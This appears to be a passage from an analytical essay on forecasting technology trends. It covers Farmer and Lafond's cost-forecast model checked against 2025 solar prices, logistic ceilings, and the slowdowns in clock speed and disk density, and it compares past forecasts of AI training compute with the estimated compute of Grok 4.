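Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. The log cost of transistors fell by 0.50 a year with a volatility of 0.24, while that of ethylene, an industrial chemical, fell by 0.06 a year with a volatility of 0.06. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this pattern. Forecasts for a technology with a short doubling time may need a wider error range than forecasts for a slower one.

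There was some sign that forecasts more than 11 years ahead tended to overestimate progress slightly, but the evidence is thin because few of the series are long enough to test such forecasts. By contrast, the same kind of rule underestimated how fast costs would fall for the six energy technologies in the previous section.

### A forecast of solar prices, checked twelve years later

Farmer and Lafond also used the model to forecast the price of solar modules. They started from a 2013 price of $0.82 per watt and used a drift of −0.10, a volatility of 0.15, 33 yearly changes and a θ of 0.63. These values are enough to calculate a forecast for 2025.

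The logarithm of the price should fall by 12 × 0.10, or 1.2, so the median forecast is $0.82 × e^(−1.2), or $0.25. The variance of the log price is the squared volatility, 0.0225, times τ + τ²/m, which is 12 + 144/33, or 16.4. That gives 0.37, and carry-over raises it to 0.67. The standard deviation is therefore 0.82, and 95% of outcomes should fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the median, or a factor of five, which is a range of $0.05 to $1.23.

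Those figures are in 2013 dollars. Overall US prices rose by a little over a third between 2013 and 2025, so in 2025 dollars the median is about 34 cents and the range is about 7 cents to $1.67.

*Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), a report by the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), gives average 2025 prices for modules sold in Europe. Bifacial modules, which collect light on both sides and make up most of the market, cost 27 cents per watt, and high-efficiency modules cost 15 cents. The median forecast was therefore a quarter too high for bifacial modules and 2.2 times the actual price for high-efficiency ones. Both prices are well inside the 95% range, and the lower one is about one standard deviation below the median.

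European prices are a reasonable stand-in for the series that Farmer and Lafond used, and Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* combines the two in one record. But 2025 was unusual because Chinese factories had built far more capacity than they could use and often sold modules near or below production cost. Dardour and colleagues judge that prices had reached a floor by the end of the year. Some of the apparent progress since 2013 may therefore reflect manufacturers' losses, in which case the median was closer to the production cost than to the price.

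The range was so wide that the actual price was unlikely to fall outside it. Its top was 50% above the 2013 price, and Farmer and Lafond put the chance that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013 at about 5%. With the same drift and volatility but only five years of data, the 95% range would have run from about one-twelfth of the median to about 12 times the median. One successful forecast is therefore weak evidence for the model, and the main reason to trust the range is the thousands of hindcasts.

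Nagy and colleagues fitted Moore's law to the cost of electricity from home solar systems up to 2009. They forecast 6 cents per kilowatt-hour for 2020, with a likely error of a factor of two either way, and 2 cents for 2030. Dardour and colleagues put the 2020 cost from new large plants at 6.1 cents in 2025 dollars, almost exactly as forecast. The two figures are roughly comparable because large plants produced electricity for about two-thirds of the home cost, which nearly cancels the inflation of a little over 40% since 2010. However, the cost from new large plants has stayed near 4.4 cents since 2023 and would have to fall by more than half to match the forecast for 2030.

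### Does production predict better than time?

Lafond and colleagues then derived a similar error formula for Wright's law and tested it on 51 of the technologies. Their Wright's law forecasts used actual future production, while their Moore's law forecasts used only past costs. Even so, the Wright's law forecasts were only slightly more accurate, and when one law's forecast was far off, the other's was usually off in the same direction by a similar amount.

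Their explanation is that cumulative production is much smoother than yearly production. A factory that halves its output for a year still adds to the total. For black-and-white televisions, the standard deviation of yearly growth was 0.37 for production but only 0.09 for cumulative production. Because cumulative production rises so steadily, it adds little information to a forecast based on time alone. Wright's law could do better where production growth fluctuates a lot, but the database has few such cases.

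Other researchers disagree about which law is closer to the truth. Lafond and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Alberth that found Wright's law much better than a time trend. Funk and Magee, by contrast, pointed to technologies that improved considerably before anyone had produced much of them. Nordhaus and others argue that falling prices also increase production, because people buy more. Production and cost would then be correlated even if producers learned nothing.

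Whether production or time drives costs down matters more for policy than for forecasting. If production does, a government can make solar power cheaper by subsidising it early, but if costs fall with time alone, the government pays more to get the same panels sooner. Data in which production and time increase together cannot show which explanation is correct.

IRENA's cost outlook uses Wright's law with a demand response added, so that lower costs raise installations, which lower costs further. It estimates the cost reduction per doubling of solar capacity at 34% for the world, 49% for Europe and 15% for Brazil. These figures cover whole installed systems, including local labour and permits, but gaps this large are hard to attribute to differences in how fast people learn. Europe makes about 1% of the world's panels and imports most of what it installs, so its prices fall because of production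 elsewhere. A forecast based on Wright's law can therefore depend heavily on whose production is counted.

Tests by other groups are more limited. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field, describes a test by Zhang and colleagues, who fitted Moore's law to the number of transistors on processors from 1970 to 2014. All the figures for 2014 to 2018 fell within their forecast range, but four years is a short test after 44 years of data. The review also reports a comparison in which a Lotka–Volterra model, a type that ecologists developed for interacting species, predicted more accurately than Moore's law. A plain exponential is therefore a benchmark for other models to beat, as Farmer and Lafond also present it.

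### Technologies that survived and improved

The tests on 62, 53 and 51 technologies use much the same database, which comes largely from published studies of falling costs. Such studies rarely cover products that failed, and Lafond and colleagues say the sample probably has a strong bias.

Farmer and Lafond add to the problem by dropping the 13 technologies without significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, crude oil, corn and gas pipelines. They judged significance from each technology's full record, which a forecaster at the time could not have seen. If a technology's cost had fallen for ten years and then risen for ten, it would probably have failed the test, and the forecasts that missed the reversal would have been excluded. Removing half of the remaining technologies at random did not change the results, but this does not test the effect of excluding technologies that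 failed to improve significantly. The omitted errors could be large. For decades, expert forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three.

The sample is also narrow. Of the 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals or metals, and only four are computer or electronic hardware. Much of the chemical data comes from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book, so those series stop just before the 1973 oil crisis, which sharply raised the cost of raw materials for plastics and other petrochemicals. If the series had run for another decade, the hindcasts would probably have been far too optimistic more often.

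### Costs and quantities

None of the three tests on that database measures how well one can extrapolate a quantity such as training compute. Farmer and Lafond used only cost per unit, partly because it is comparable across technologies. A cost can keep falling by 10% a year for a very long time without reaching a limit, whereas a quantity that keeps growing uses up money, materials or customers.

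Their paper's forecast of solar prices was somewhat too cautious, but its extrapolation of the quantity of solar energy over the same years was far too high. They extended the growth of solar energy and found that it could supply 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. In 2025 solar supplied less than a tenth of the world's electricity, and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use.

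Training compute also grows faster than any technology in the sample. At 5x a year, its natural logarithm rises by 1.6 annually. The fastest technology that Farmer and Lafond tested was DNA sequencing, whose cost fell at about half that rate, with a volatility as large as its drift. A forecaster could still use the τ + τ²/m formula for compute, since its reasoning applies to any series that follows a random walk with drift, but the evidence that real errors match the formula comes from slower trends.

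### A drift that never changes

The model assumes that each technology has a constant drift. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that trends sometimes break, and note that their hindcasts include several breaks, so the measured errors already reflect them. These breaks were too small or too rare to make the forecasts inaccurate overall, but that result is an average over many technologies and gives little assurance about a single technology whose trend is about to break. Even computing has not improved at a constant rate over long periods. Nagy and colleagues cite evidence that information technology has improved faster than exponentially, and conclude that Moore's law is a reasonable approximation only over short spans.

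Solar power may be a test of the assumption that a trend will continue at a constant rate. Dardour and colleagues project that the installed cost of large solar plants could fall by 39% from 2025 to 2030, or about 9% a year, and by only another 14% from 2030 to 2035, or about 3% a year.

A forecaster relying on the random-walk model would be slow to notice a change in trend. Suppose a cost with solar's volatility had fallen at a log rate of 0.10 a year for decades and then slowed to 0.03. Five years later, the average rate over the past 33 years would still be 0.09. The average over the latest five years would be near 0.03, but its standard error would be about 0.07, as large as the slowdown, so the forecaster could not tell whether the trend had changed or the technology had just had a few bad years.

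## Why do doubling trends end, and can the end be seen in advance?

Self-reinforcing growth slows once it starts to use up something it depends on, such as customers, materials or room on a chip. The standard model is the logistic curve, which stays close to an exponential until shortly before it levels off, so the end is hard to predict from trend data alone. Engineers have sometimes seen the end coming earlier because they understood what was driving a trend, but they have also predicted many endings that did not happen.

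### The logistic curve

Under logistic growth, a quantity x starts out growing at a rate r, and the rate falls as x approaches a ceiling, K:

growth rate = r(1 − x/K)

The quantity grows at 99% of its original rate when it is at 1% of the ceiling, 90% when it is at 10% of the ceiling, and 50% when it is at half the ceiling.

The formula also gives the time needed to move from one fraction of the ceiling to another. The ratio of the current value to the remaining distance to the ceiling, x/(K − x), grows at the original rate throughout. This ratio is 1/9 at 10% of the ceiling and 1 at half the ceiling. That ninefold increase takes log₂ 9, or about 3.2, of the original doubling times. A technology that initially doubled every year would therefore go from a tenth of its ceiling to half of it in a little over three years.

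| Share of the ceiling | Growth rate compared with the original | Original doubling times left until half the ceiling | How far the original exponential is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 6.6 | 1% |
| 10% | 90% | 3.2 | 11% |
| 25% | 75% | 1.6 | 33% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 2-fold |
| 90% | 10% | passed 3.2 ago | 10-fold |

When the quantity reaches a tenth of its ceiling, a forecast that extends the original exponential is only 11% too high. Nagy and colleagues' hindcasts typically missed by about 9% just one year ahead, so an 11% error would not stand out. About six doubling times later, the same forecast is ten times too high.

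Yearly additions give no better warning. The amount added each year keeps rising until the quantity reaches half its ceiling, which is the curve's inflection point. A technology's annual sales can therefore set a new record every year until then.

### Estimating a ceiling from early data

While x is small compared with K, the term in brackets is close to 1 whatever K is. Forecasters can therefore estimate the growth rate from early data but learn almost nothing about the ceiling. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme case in which growth is exactly exponential up to half the ceiling and then begins to slow. Until that point, curves with different ceilings can be identical, so even unlimited perfect measurements could not tell them apart.

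Sandberg and colleagues find that S-curves fitted to unfinished trends tend to put the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. In July 2020, for example, a team using a logistic model forecast a total of about 14 million COVID-19 infections worldwide, and within 14 months the count was at least ten times that. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound, unless there is reason to expect growth to meet resistance unusually early.

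The same thing happened in AI. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models and put the inflection point in June 2025, eight months before they published. Alexander (2026) recounts in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* that the next model released was well above the curve. Ge and colleagues had said they were not forecasting, only showing that the data could not rule out a plateau. The data still cannot rule one out, because a higher data point raises the fitted ceiling without removing it.

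Debecker and Modis (1994) made the most careful estimate of the uncertainty in a fitted ceiling, running about 35,000 fits on simulated data for *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*. If the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one with 90% confidence. But a quantity that has reached half its ceiling has only one doubling left, so the ceiling becomes measurable only when nearly all the doublings are over.

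The simulations also assume that the process is logistic. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, warns that all fitting programs tend to underestimate the ceiling. He compensates by running several fits and keeping the highest plausible ceiling. Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later.

Even a visible slowdown doesn't reliably show that a trend is ending. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted an epidemic model to Spanish COVID-19 cases up to 29 March 2020, about two weeks into the lockdown, when growth was already slowing. The model gave a 26% chance that cases would peak under the lockdown and a 74% chance that they would keep growing exponentially at a slower rate. Cases did peak in mid-April, but Spain had tightened the lockdown on 30 March, so the outcome doesn't show that the odds were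 wrong. Moore's law also slowed after 1975, then continued at the slower rate for decades.

### Processor clock speed

A processor's clock speed is the number of cycles it runs each second. Intel (2003) calculated that clock speed had risen 20,000-fold in 30 years, or 39% a year, doubling every 25 months. The rise then stopped at around 4 GHz, or 4 billion cycles a second.

The growth depended on a rule, now called Dennard scaling, that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM published in 1974. The power a transistor uses for switching is proportional to CV²f, where C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. If engineers shrink every dimension to 0.7 times its former size and cut the voltage by the same factor, capacitance also falls to 0.7 times its former value, and the transistor can switch 1.4 times as fast. Its power use is then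 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half, of what it was. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so the chip produces no more heat than before. While Dennard scaling lasted, each generation of chips was faster and denser without using more power.

If the voltage stays the same, each smaller and faster transistor uses as much power as the old one. Twice as many fit in the same area, so the heat per square millimetre doubles with every generation.

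Leakage forced engineers to stop cutting the voltage. A transistor lets a little current through even when it is switched off. To stay fast at a lower supply voltage, it must also switch on at a lower voltage, and each reduction of about a tenth of a volt in that threshold raises the leakage roughly tenfold. This relationship depends on temperature, not on the transistor's size, so shrinking the transistor further doesn't help. ACM Queue's *Getting Gigascale Chips* (2003) described leakage as already close to half of a chip's total power, the point beyond which lowering the voltage further makes no sense. A year later Intel cancelled its planned 4 GHz Pentium 4. Naffziger (2006), in a talk to chip designers, showed clock speeds levelling off because of limits on power.

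Meanwhile, chipmakers and their suppliers published a shared plan, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), which looked about 15 years ahead. The 1999 edition projected clock speeds of 4.15 GHz in 2005 (Design & Reuse, 2001), and the 2001 edition projected 11.5 GHz in 2010 (Kahng, 2002). ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003) raised the 2010 figure to 15.1 GHz and projected 53.2 GHz for 2018. The fastest desktop processors of 2018 ran at about 5 GHz.

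In the 2003 edition, the committee predicted a slowdown, but a much smaller one than occurred. Continued growth of 39% a year would have taken clock speeds to more than 400 GHz by 2018, and the committee expected only about half that rate. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, a forum post comparing the editions, found that the committee cut its projection to about 8% a year in 2007, starting from 4.7 GHz. That still implies about 11 GHz in 2018, twice the actual speed.

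Transistors kept getting smaller throughout this period. *Live Law, Dying Corollaries* (2005) describes how chipmakers used the extra transistors to put two processors on a single chip. A forecaster extrapolating from the chips of 2003 would have predicted transistor counts well but clock speeds very badly.

### Disk storage density

Hard disks improved for even longer. Scientific American's *Kryder's Law* reported in 2005 that bits per square inch had grown from 2,000 in 1956 to 100 billion, doubling about every 23 months. The law is named after Mark Kryder, former chief technology officer of the disk maker Seagate.

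Kryder and Kim (2009), in *After Hard Drives*, forecast the progress of disks to judge which of 13 newer kinds of memory might replace them by 2020. According to the news report *What Comes After Hard Drives?* (2009), a two-disk laptop drive would hold more than 14 terabytes and cost about $40 in 2020 if progress continued at its current pace. Drives of that type held 2 terabytes and cost about $60 in 2020. The capacity forecast was seven times too high, and the cost per terabyte was about ten times the projection.

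Such drives held about 500 gigabytes in 2009, so the projection implied growth of 35% a year, or a doubling time of a little over two years. Actual growth was about 13% a year, which doubles capacity in five and a half years. The slowdown began around 2010, before the 2011 floods in Thailand that shut several disk factories, so the floods did not start it.

Physics was a large part of why growth in disk storage density slowed. A disk stores each bit in a patch of tiny magnetic grains. If the grains are too small, ordinary heat can flip their magnetisation and erase the data. Engineers can use a material that resists flipping, but then the writing head is too weak to magnetise it. The planned solution was to heat each spot with a laser while writing. Seagate had expected to introduce this around 2009, but did not ship such drives in large volumes until 2024.

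By 2014 the shortfall was obvious, and The Register (2014) reported that each gain in density was becoming harder and much more expensive. A month later, AIwire's *Storage Roadmap Sees 100 TB Drives by ’25* (2014) reported that an industry consortium still projected growth of 30% a year and 100-terabyte drives by 2025. The largest drives available in 2025 held 36 terabytes.

Kryder and Kim also expected flash memory, the main rival to disks, to reach technical limits before 2020 and stop improving. They were right that flash cells could not keep shrinking, but manufacturers began stacking the cells in layers, more than 100 deep by 2020, and flash replaced disks in most laptops. The study was too optimistic about disks and too pessimistic about flash, though it correctly predicted that disks would still be the cheapest per terabyte.

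*Where's My Petabyte Disk Drive?* revisits its author's 2002 forecast that disk drives would hold a petabyte, or 1,000 terabytes, by 2016. The largest drives that year held 10 terabytes. Capacity had still grown by about 37% a year since 2002, so most of the hundredfold error came from extrapolating from the five fastest years on record.

### Why Moore's law outlasted forecasts of its end

Claims that Moore's law was about to end have appeared every five to ten years since the 1980s, according to ITRS's *Looking to the Future*. The roadmap committee gave a similar warning in the 1999 roadmap, which described a "Red Brick Wall" of problems without known solutions that could block further shrinking by 2005. The 2001 edition brought the date forward to as early as 2003.

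Intel's Pentium 4 had 42 million transistors in 2000, and Nvidia's H100 had 80 billion in 2022. Transistor counts therefore doubled about every two years, the pace Moore forecast in 1975. But the H100 chip has nearly four times the area, so the number of transistors per square millimetre doubled only about every 29 months.

The committee greatly overestimated clock speed but, using the same data, underestimated how fast transistors would shrink. In its 1994 plan, it assumed that dimensions would fall by 30% every three years, but from 1995 to 2001 they fell that much every two years. In the document that projected 53 GHz, it went back to assuming three-year steps for the years after 2003.

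The usual explanation for such a long run is that several S-curves followed one another. ITRS describes how, in chips, one type of transistor replaced another three times, then new materials took over when plain shrinking stopped working, and then chipmakers began building upwards. Each method levelled off, but the next was ready in time, and people who saw one method reach its limit mistook that for the end of the trend. This explanation is partly right, but it makes the law hard to refute. If any new way of improving chips counts as a continuation, only a complete halt could count as the end, and the loss of clock-speed growth is ignored.

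Stacked S-curves produce steady growth only if new curves start as fast as old ones level off. Ge and colleagues model capability as several S-curves multiplied together. When quantities multiply, their growth rates add, so four components that each grow at rate r give a total rate of 4r. The total falls to 3r when the first component levels off, to 2r when the second does, and to zero when all four have.

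Trends sometimes end because nobody pays to develop the next technology needed to continue them. Alexander gives the example of airspeed records, which rose through several generations of engines to about 3,500 km/h. The record has stood since 1976 because neither governments nor companies wanted a faster aircraft enough to develop a new kind of engine.

A shared roadmap makes it more likely that the next method will be ready. A chipmaker cannot move to smaller transistors unless other firms have developed the optics, chemicals and test equipment, and none of those firms wants to invest years before its customers need the product. A published date lets them all prepare for the same year. The roadmap also helped to cause the progress it forecast. ITRS reports that companies treated its figures as targets to beat, which quickly made parts of the roadmap obsolete.

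Coordination of this kind has limits. Chipmakers had a roadmap for clock speed and the disk industry had one for density, but both trends still slowed. An agreed date helps firms solve a problem when a solution is within reach, but it could not change how current leakage in transistors depends on temperature. And since the chip roadmap's numbers were partly goals, its misses are not quite the same as failed forecasts, even though many readers used the numbers as forecasts.

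### Which signs gave warning?

Nearly every trend faced a known physical limit, including the trends that continued. In the case of the Red Brick Wall, engineers worried about two kinds of leakage. One was current passing through the layer that insulates a transistor's control electrode, because that layer had become only a few atoms thick. Articles from 2000 on the coming wall stressed this problem, and Intel solved it in 2007 with a different insulating material. The other was leakage through switched-off transistors, which ended the growth in clock speed. Dennard's 1974 paper had already stated that this leakage would not improve as transistors shrank.

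Both limits were real, but only the first depended on a material that engineers could replace. Asking whether each limit applied to one material or to every device of that type would have helped to distinguish them. It would not have given a date, since people had known about the second kind of leakage for 30 years before it stopped anything. Leakage as a share of total power did suggest a date, because in 2003 it was nearing the level where cutting the voltage stops being worthwhile.

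Splitting a trend into its inputs gave a more precise warning, as it had for Moore in 1975. Clock speed had been doubling with each generation of chips. Faster transistors contributed a factor of about 1.4, and dividing the processor's work into shorter steps, so that each cycle had less to do, contributed the other 1.4. In the late 1990s a cycle lasted as long as 32 switching delays of a simple circuit. Engineers knew that it could not go below about six to eight delays and that gains would shrink well before then. Shortening the steps could therefore double clock speed about twice more at most, and the projections in the 2001 roadmap correctly stopped relying on it.

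The committee did not examine the first input as closely. The 2003 edition projected that between 2003 and 2009 clock speed would rise 4.2-fold, voltage would fall from 1.2 to 1.0 volts, dimensions would halve, and the number of transistors on a processor would quadruple. By Dennard's formula, switching power would then rise by a factor of 4 × 0.5 × (1.0/1.2)² × 4.2, or nearly sixfold. But the power limit in the same edition rose only from 149 to 210 watts, or 1.4-fold. The calculation is rough, and designers can save power by leaving parts of a chip idle, but they would have had to close a fourfold gap even before counting leakage. Anyone with the published tables could have seen in 2003 that the clock-speed figures were doubtful.

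Rising cost per doubling is a weaker sign that a trend will end. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Costs had therefore risen for over 40 years without ending the trend, because chip revenue was growing too. Disk makers also faced rising costs, but they sold fewer than half as many drives in 2020 as in 2010. The cost of the next doubling matters mainly relative to what customers will pay for it, and forecasters now compare the two for AI chips and data centres.

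### Is a trend without a cause good evidence?

The physicist David Deutsch argues that a prediction that a trend will continue is worthless without a good explanation of what causes the trend, one that could not easily be altered to fit a different outcome. The logistic curve supports this view, because the same data fit both a trend with many doublings left and one with only three, and telling them apart requires information from outside the data. Extrapolations can also contradict one another. If a company's revenue kept tripling every year, it would soon exceed the size of the world economy projected from its own steady trend.

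People who argue from causes also have a poor record, at least when they predict that a limit is near. In 1956, M. King Hubbert forecast that American oil production would peak around 1970, which it did, and that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Sandberg and colleagues show a long series of later predictions of an imminent world peak, nearly all of which failed, although oil is finite and the data are good. Even the American peak was not final, because new drilling methods took production past the 1970 level in 2018. The forum post on the roadmaps reports that Dennard answered "Betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game" when asked whether the industry's projections had been wishful thinking.

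Alexander proposes Lindy's law as the default for anyone who does not understand what drives a trend. Under this law, a process that has lasted T years has a T/(T + t) chance of lasting at least t more years, so it has an even chance of lasting at least as long again. He dates rapid AI progress from 2019, which makes the trend seven years old and implies a 22% chance that it ends within the next two years. He thinks people who expect an earlier end should explain what is wrong with this default or present their own model.

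The rule is simple and gives a probability, but that probability depends on the starting date. Someone who dated the AI trend from 2010 would put the chance of it ending within two years at 11%, half as much. The rule would also have done badly on the trends that broke. Clock speeds had been rising for 32 years in 2003, so Lindy's law would have given a 6% chance of the trend ending within two years. These cases are well known because the trends broke, so they can't show how often the rule fails. Nobody seems to have tested it on a fair sample of technologies.

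Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts are better evidence that extrapolation works without a causal account, though mostly for slow-moving costs and for horizons up to 20 years. A general statement that growth must stop somewhere should change an extrapolated forecast very little, because it is equally true of trends with one doubling left and trends with twenty. A claim such as the power calculation for the 2003 roadmap deserves far more weight, because it applied to every design of the kind the industry planned to build, used measured quantities, and put the conflict within six years. Most predictions of the end of Moore's law identified the limit of only one technique and assumed that no other would replace it.

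## How well was the growth of AI training compute forecast?

Since 2020, the compute used to train leading language models has grown about 5x a year, doubling every five months. The best-known early estimate, from 2018, put growth far too high, and most of the people who corrected it in 2021 and 2022 expected far too little growth. Estimates from 2024 have held up well so far, but AI companies now disclose so little that many of the compute figures used to check them are also estimates.

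### Spending, price-performance and time

The compute in a training run depends on the developer's spending on chips, the chips' speed per dollar and the length of the run. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman et al., 2024) estimated that the cost of buying the hardware for the largest runs grew 2.5x a year from 2016 to 2023. It used growth rates of 1.38x a year for speed per dollar and 1.2x for run length. Multiplying the three gives 4.1x a year, which agrees with direct measurements of training compute. On a log scale, spending accounts for about two-thirds of that growth.

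The purchase cost greatly overstates the cost of a single run, because the chips can later train other models. The hardware for OpenAI's GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy, but Cottier and colleagues counted only the value the chips lost during the run, plus electricity, which came to $40 million. Amortised costs calculated this way grew 2.4x a year. Unlike the purchase cost, the amortised cost rises when a run takes longer, so a forecaster who starts from it and also multiplies by the length of the run would count that length twice.

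In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that training costs were growing 3.5x a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49x a year. Multiplying the two gives 5.2x, close to Epoch's estimate of 5x a year for training compute, although the performance-per-dollar figure covers only the years since 2023.

Performance per dollar has improved unevenly, and more slowly than spending has grown. Epoch AI's rate of 1.49x a year, adjusted for inflation, is equivalent to doubling every 1.7 years. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. Someone who fitted a line in mid-2024 would have concluded that progress had almost stopped. Cottier and colleagues used a rate from a longer record, equivalent to doubling every 2.2 years.

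Epoch AI estimated that since 2018 the number of chips in a large training run has grown 1.69x a year, the length of the run 1.53x and the speed of each chip 1.41x. By these estimates, longer runs supplied about a third of the growth in training compute. Epoch AI expects leading runs to reach nine months around 2027, beyond which longer runs stop making economic sense. Once runs stop getting longer, training compute will grow more slowly unless developers add chips faster to compensate.

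### OpenAI's estimate and the limits of money

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) was the first widely read estimate of how fast training compute was growing. It used data from 15 systems that were well known, used a lot of compute for their time and were described in enough detail to make an estimate. Where possible, the researchers counted the operations in a network's design. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by the speed of each chip, the training time and an assumed utilisation, usually about a third. For AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, the two methods agreed to within 10%.

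Training compute grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing system DeepMind published in October 2017. On the line of best fit, compute doubled every 3.4 months, or grew more than 11x a year. OpenAI warned that past trends could not show how long this growth would last, but thought it might continue for several more years.

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, asked how long anyone could afford it. He assumed that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million, including preliminary experiments, and that the price of compute would fall tenfold every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest experiment would then rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. If a technology company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, roughly the annual research budget of Amazon or Google, it could keep up for 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government could keep up for 5 or 6 years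 by spending 1% of GDP, as it did on the Manhattan Project. Specialised chips that made compute another 1,000 times cheaper would add 3 or 4 years, so the trend could last a decade at most. (A slip in the arithmetic makes most of these periods about 8% too long, which hardly matters here.)

Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told a US House committee, "We expect this to continue for the next 5 years", referring to the growth in training compute. Carey called this a bold prediction because no private company would be able to pay for that much compute by the end of the five years.

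Carey presented these periods as upper bounds, and they were correct, but the trend ended long before anyone reached the limits. When it ended, the largest runs cost around $10 million, about 1/2,000 of the $20 billion he thought a company could spend. His calculation showed that growth at that speed had to stop, but not when, or how fast growth would be afterwards.

### The pause after 2018

Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found that the compute used in the largest training run doubled less than once in the three years after OpenAI's post, compared with about ten times in the three years before it. GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. A model on OpenAI's trend line in spring 2021 would have needed about 100 times as much compute as GPT-3.

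In *AI and Compute*, a 2022 report from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser calculated what it would cost to continue the 2018 trend. If the price of compute stayed the same, training a single model would cost more than US GDP by June 2026. If compute per dollar doubled every four years, that date would move to November 2026, and if it doubled every two years, to May 2027. Cheaper compute made so little difference because demand for compute was doubling seven times as fast as compute per dollar, even at the two-year rate.

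Lohn and Musser saw signs that growth was already slowing, and concluded that the trend was "likely to break soon". They were right about the 3.4-month doubling trend, which had already ended. But they were too pessimistic in expecting progress to depend much more on efficiency than on large increases in compute. By their own calculation, a model with 100 times as many parameters as GPT-3 would need about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost $200 million, which a large technology company could easily afford. GPT-4, released a year later, used about half that much compute.

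### Six months or ten?

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected data on 123 systems instead of 15. Training compute had doubled about every 21 months until 2010, roughly in line with Moore's law, and about every 6 months since. They thought a separate group of very large models had appeared in late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, an earlier version of AlphaGo Zero. Training compute for that group doubled every 9.9 months, with a 95% interval from 7.7 to 17.1.

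This could explain why OpenAI and Lyzhov reached such different answers. Both drew one line through a small sample that mixed ordinary models with very large ones. The jump from ordinary to very large models looked like fast growth in OpenAI's data, while growth after the jump looked slow.

The 10-month doubling time for the largest models, the natural choice in 2022 for forecasting the largest training runs, turned out to be much too slow. Even the fast end of its interval was too slow. Sevilla and colleagues had warned that the slowdown might be noise, since they had only 16 such models, and said they were not confident in the distinction between the largest models and the rest.

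Two years later, with three times as much data, Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* concluded that training compute was growing 4x to 5x a year and recommended that range as a baseline for the near future. It tested the range by extrapolating from GPT-3, which used 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, to March 2023. The largest model should have used 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 4x a year, or 3 × 10²⁵ at 5x. The estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵, which is within that range.

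This hindcast is not quite fair, because the growth rates were fitted to data that included GPT-4. Epoch AI therefore also fitted trends to data from before GPT-3, which gave growth of 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models. At those rates, the largest model of March 2023 would have used between about 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in training. The actual figure is near the middle of that range on a log scale, but the top of the range is more than eight times the bottom after less than three years of extrapolation.

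### How far off was each estimate?

The largest known training run is Grok 4's, which Epoch AI estimates used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. xAI released the model in July 2025. By Lyzhov's reading, OpenAI's 2018 trend line projected that the largest run in spring 2021 would use 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Grok 4 came 51 months later, enough time for 15 doublings at 3.4 months each, or growth of about 33,000-fold. The trend therefore implied a run of about 10³⁰ FLOP, 2,000 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

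The table does the same calculation for the other growth rates.

| Growth rate | Starting point | Implied for July 2025 (FLOP) | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.4 months (OpenAI) | Fitted line, spring 2021 | 10³⁰ | 2,000 times too high |
| One doubling in three years (Lyzhov) | GPT-3, 2020 | 10²⁴ | 500 times too low |
| Doubling every 9.9 months (Sevilla and colleagues, very large models) | GPT-3, 2020 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 23 times too low |
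| Doubling every 5.7 months (Sevilla and colleagues, other models) | GPT-3, 2020 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Almost exact |
| 4x to 5x a year (Epoch AI) | Gemini Ultra, 2023 | 4.5 to 6.5 × 10²⁶ | Within a third |

Lyzhov described three years of data and did not forecast that the pause would continue, but anyone who extrapolated the pause would have been wrong by almost as much as OpenAI, in the opposite direction. Epoch AI's forecast of 4x to 5x growth was made before the outcome was known and has been close, but its small error is less impressive than it looks because it has been tested over the shortest period, 19 months.

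Starting the 2018 forecast from AlphaGo Zero would have been worse. That system used about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, well above the fitted line, and extrapolating from it overestimates Grok 4's training compute more than 50,000-fold. Farmer and Lafond found that starting from the latest value usually improves a forecast, but this depends on that value not being an outlier.

### Why the 2018 trend was too steep

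With only 15 systems, a few at either end could change the trend's slope a great deal. AlphaGo Zero, at the end, was unusual because it learned by playing millions of games against itself, whereas a language model is trained on text that people have already written. Epoch AI notes that most of AlphaGo Zero's compute went into simulating those games.

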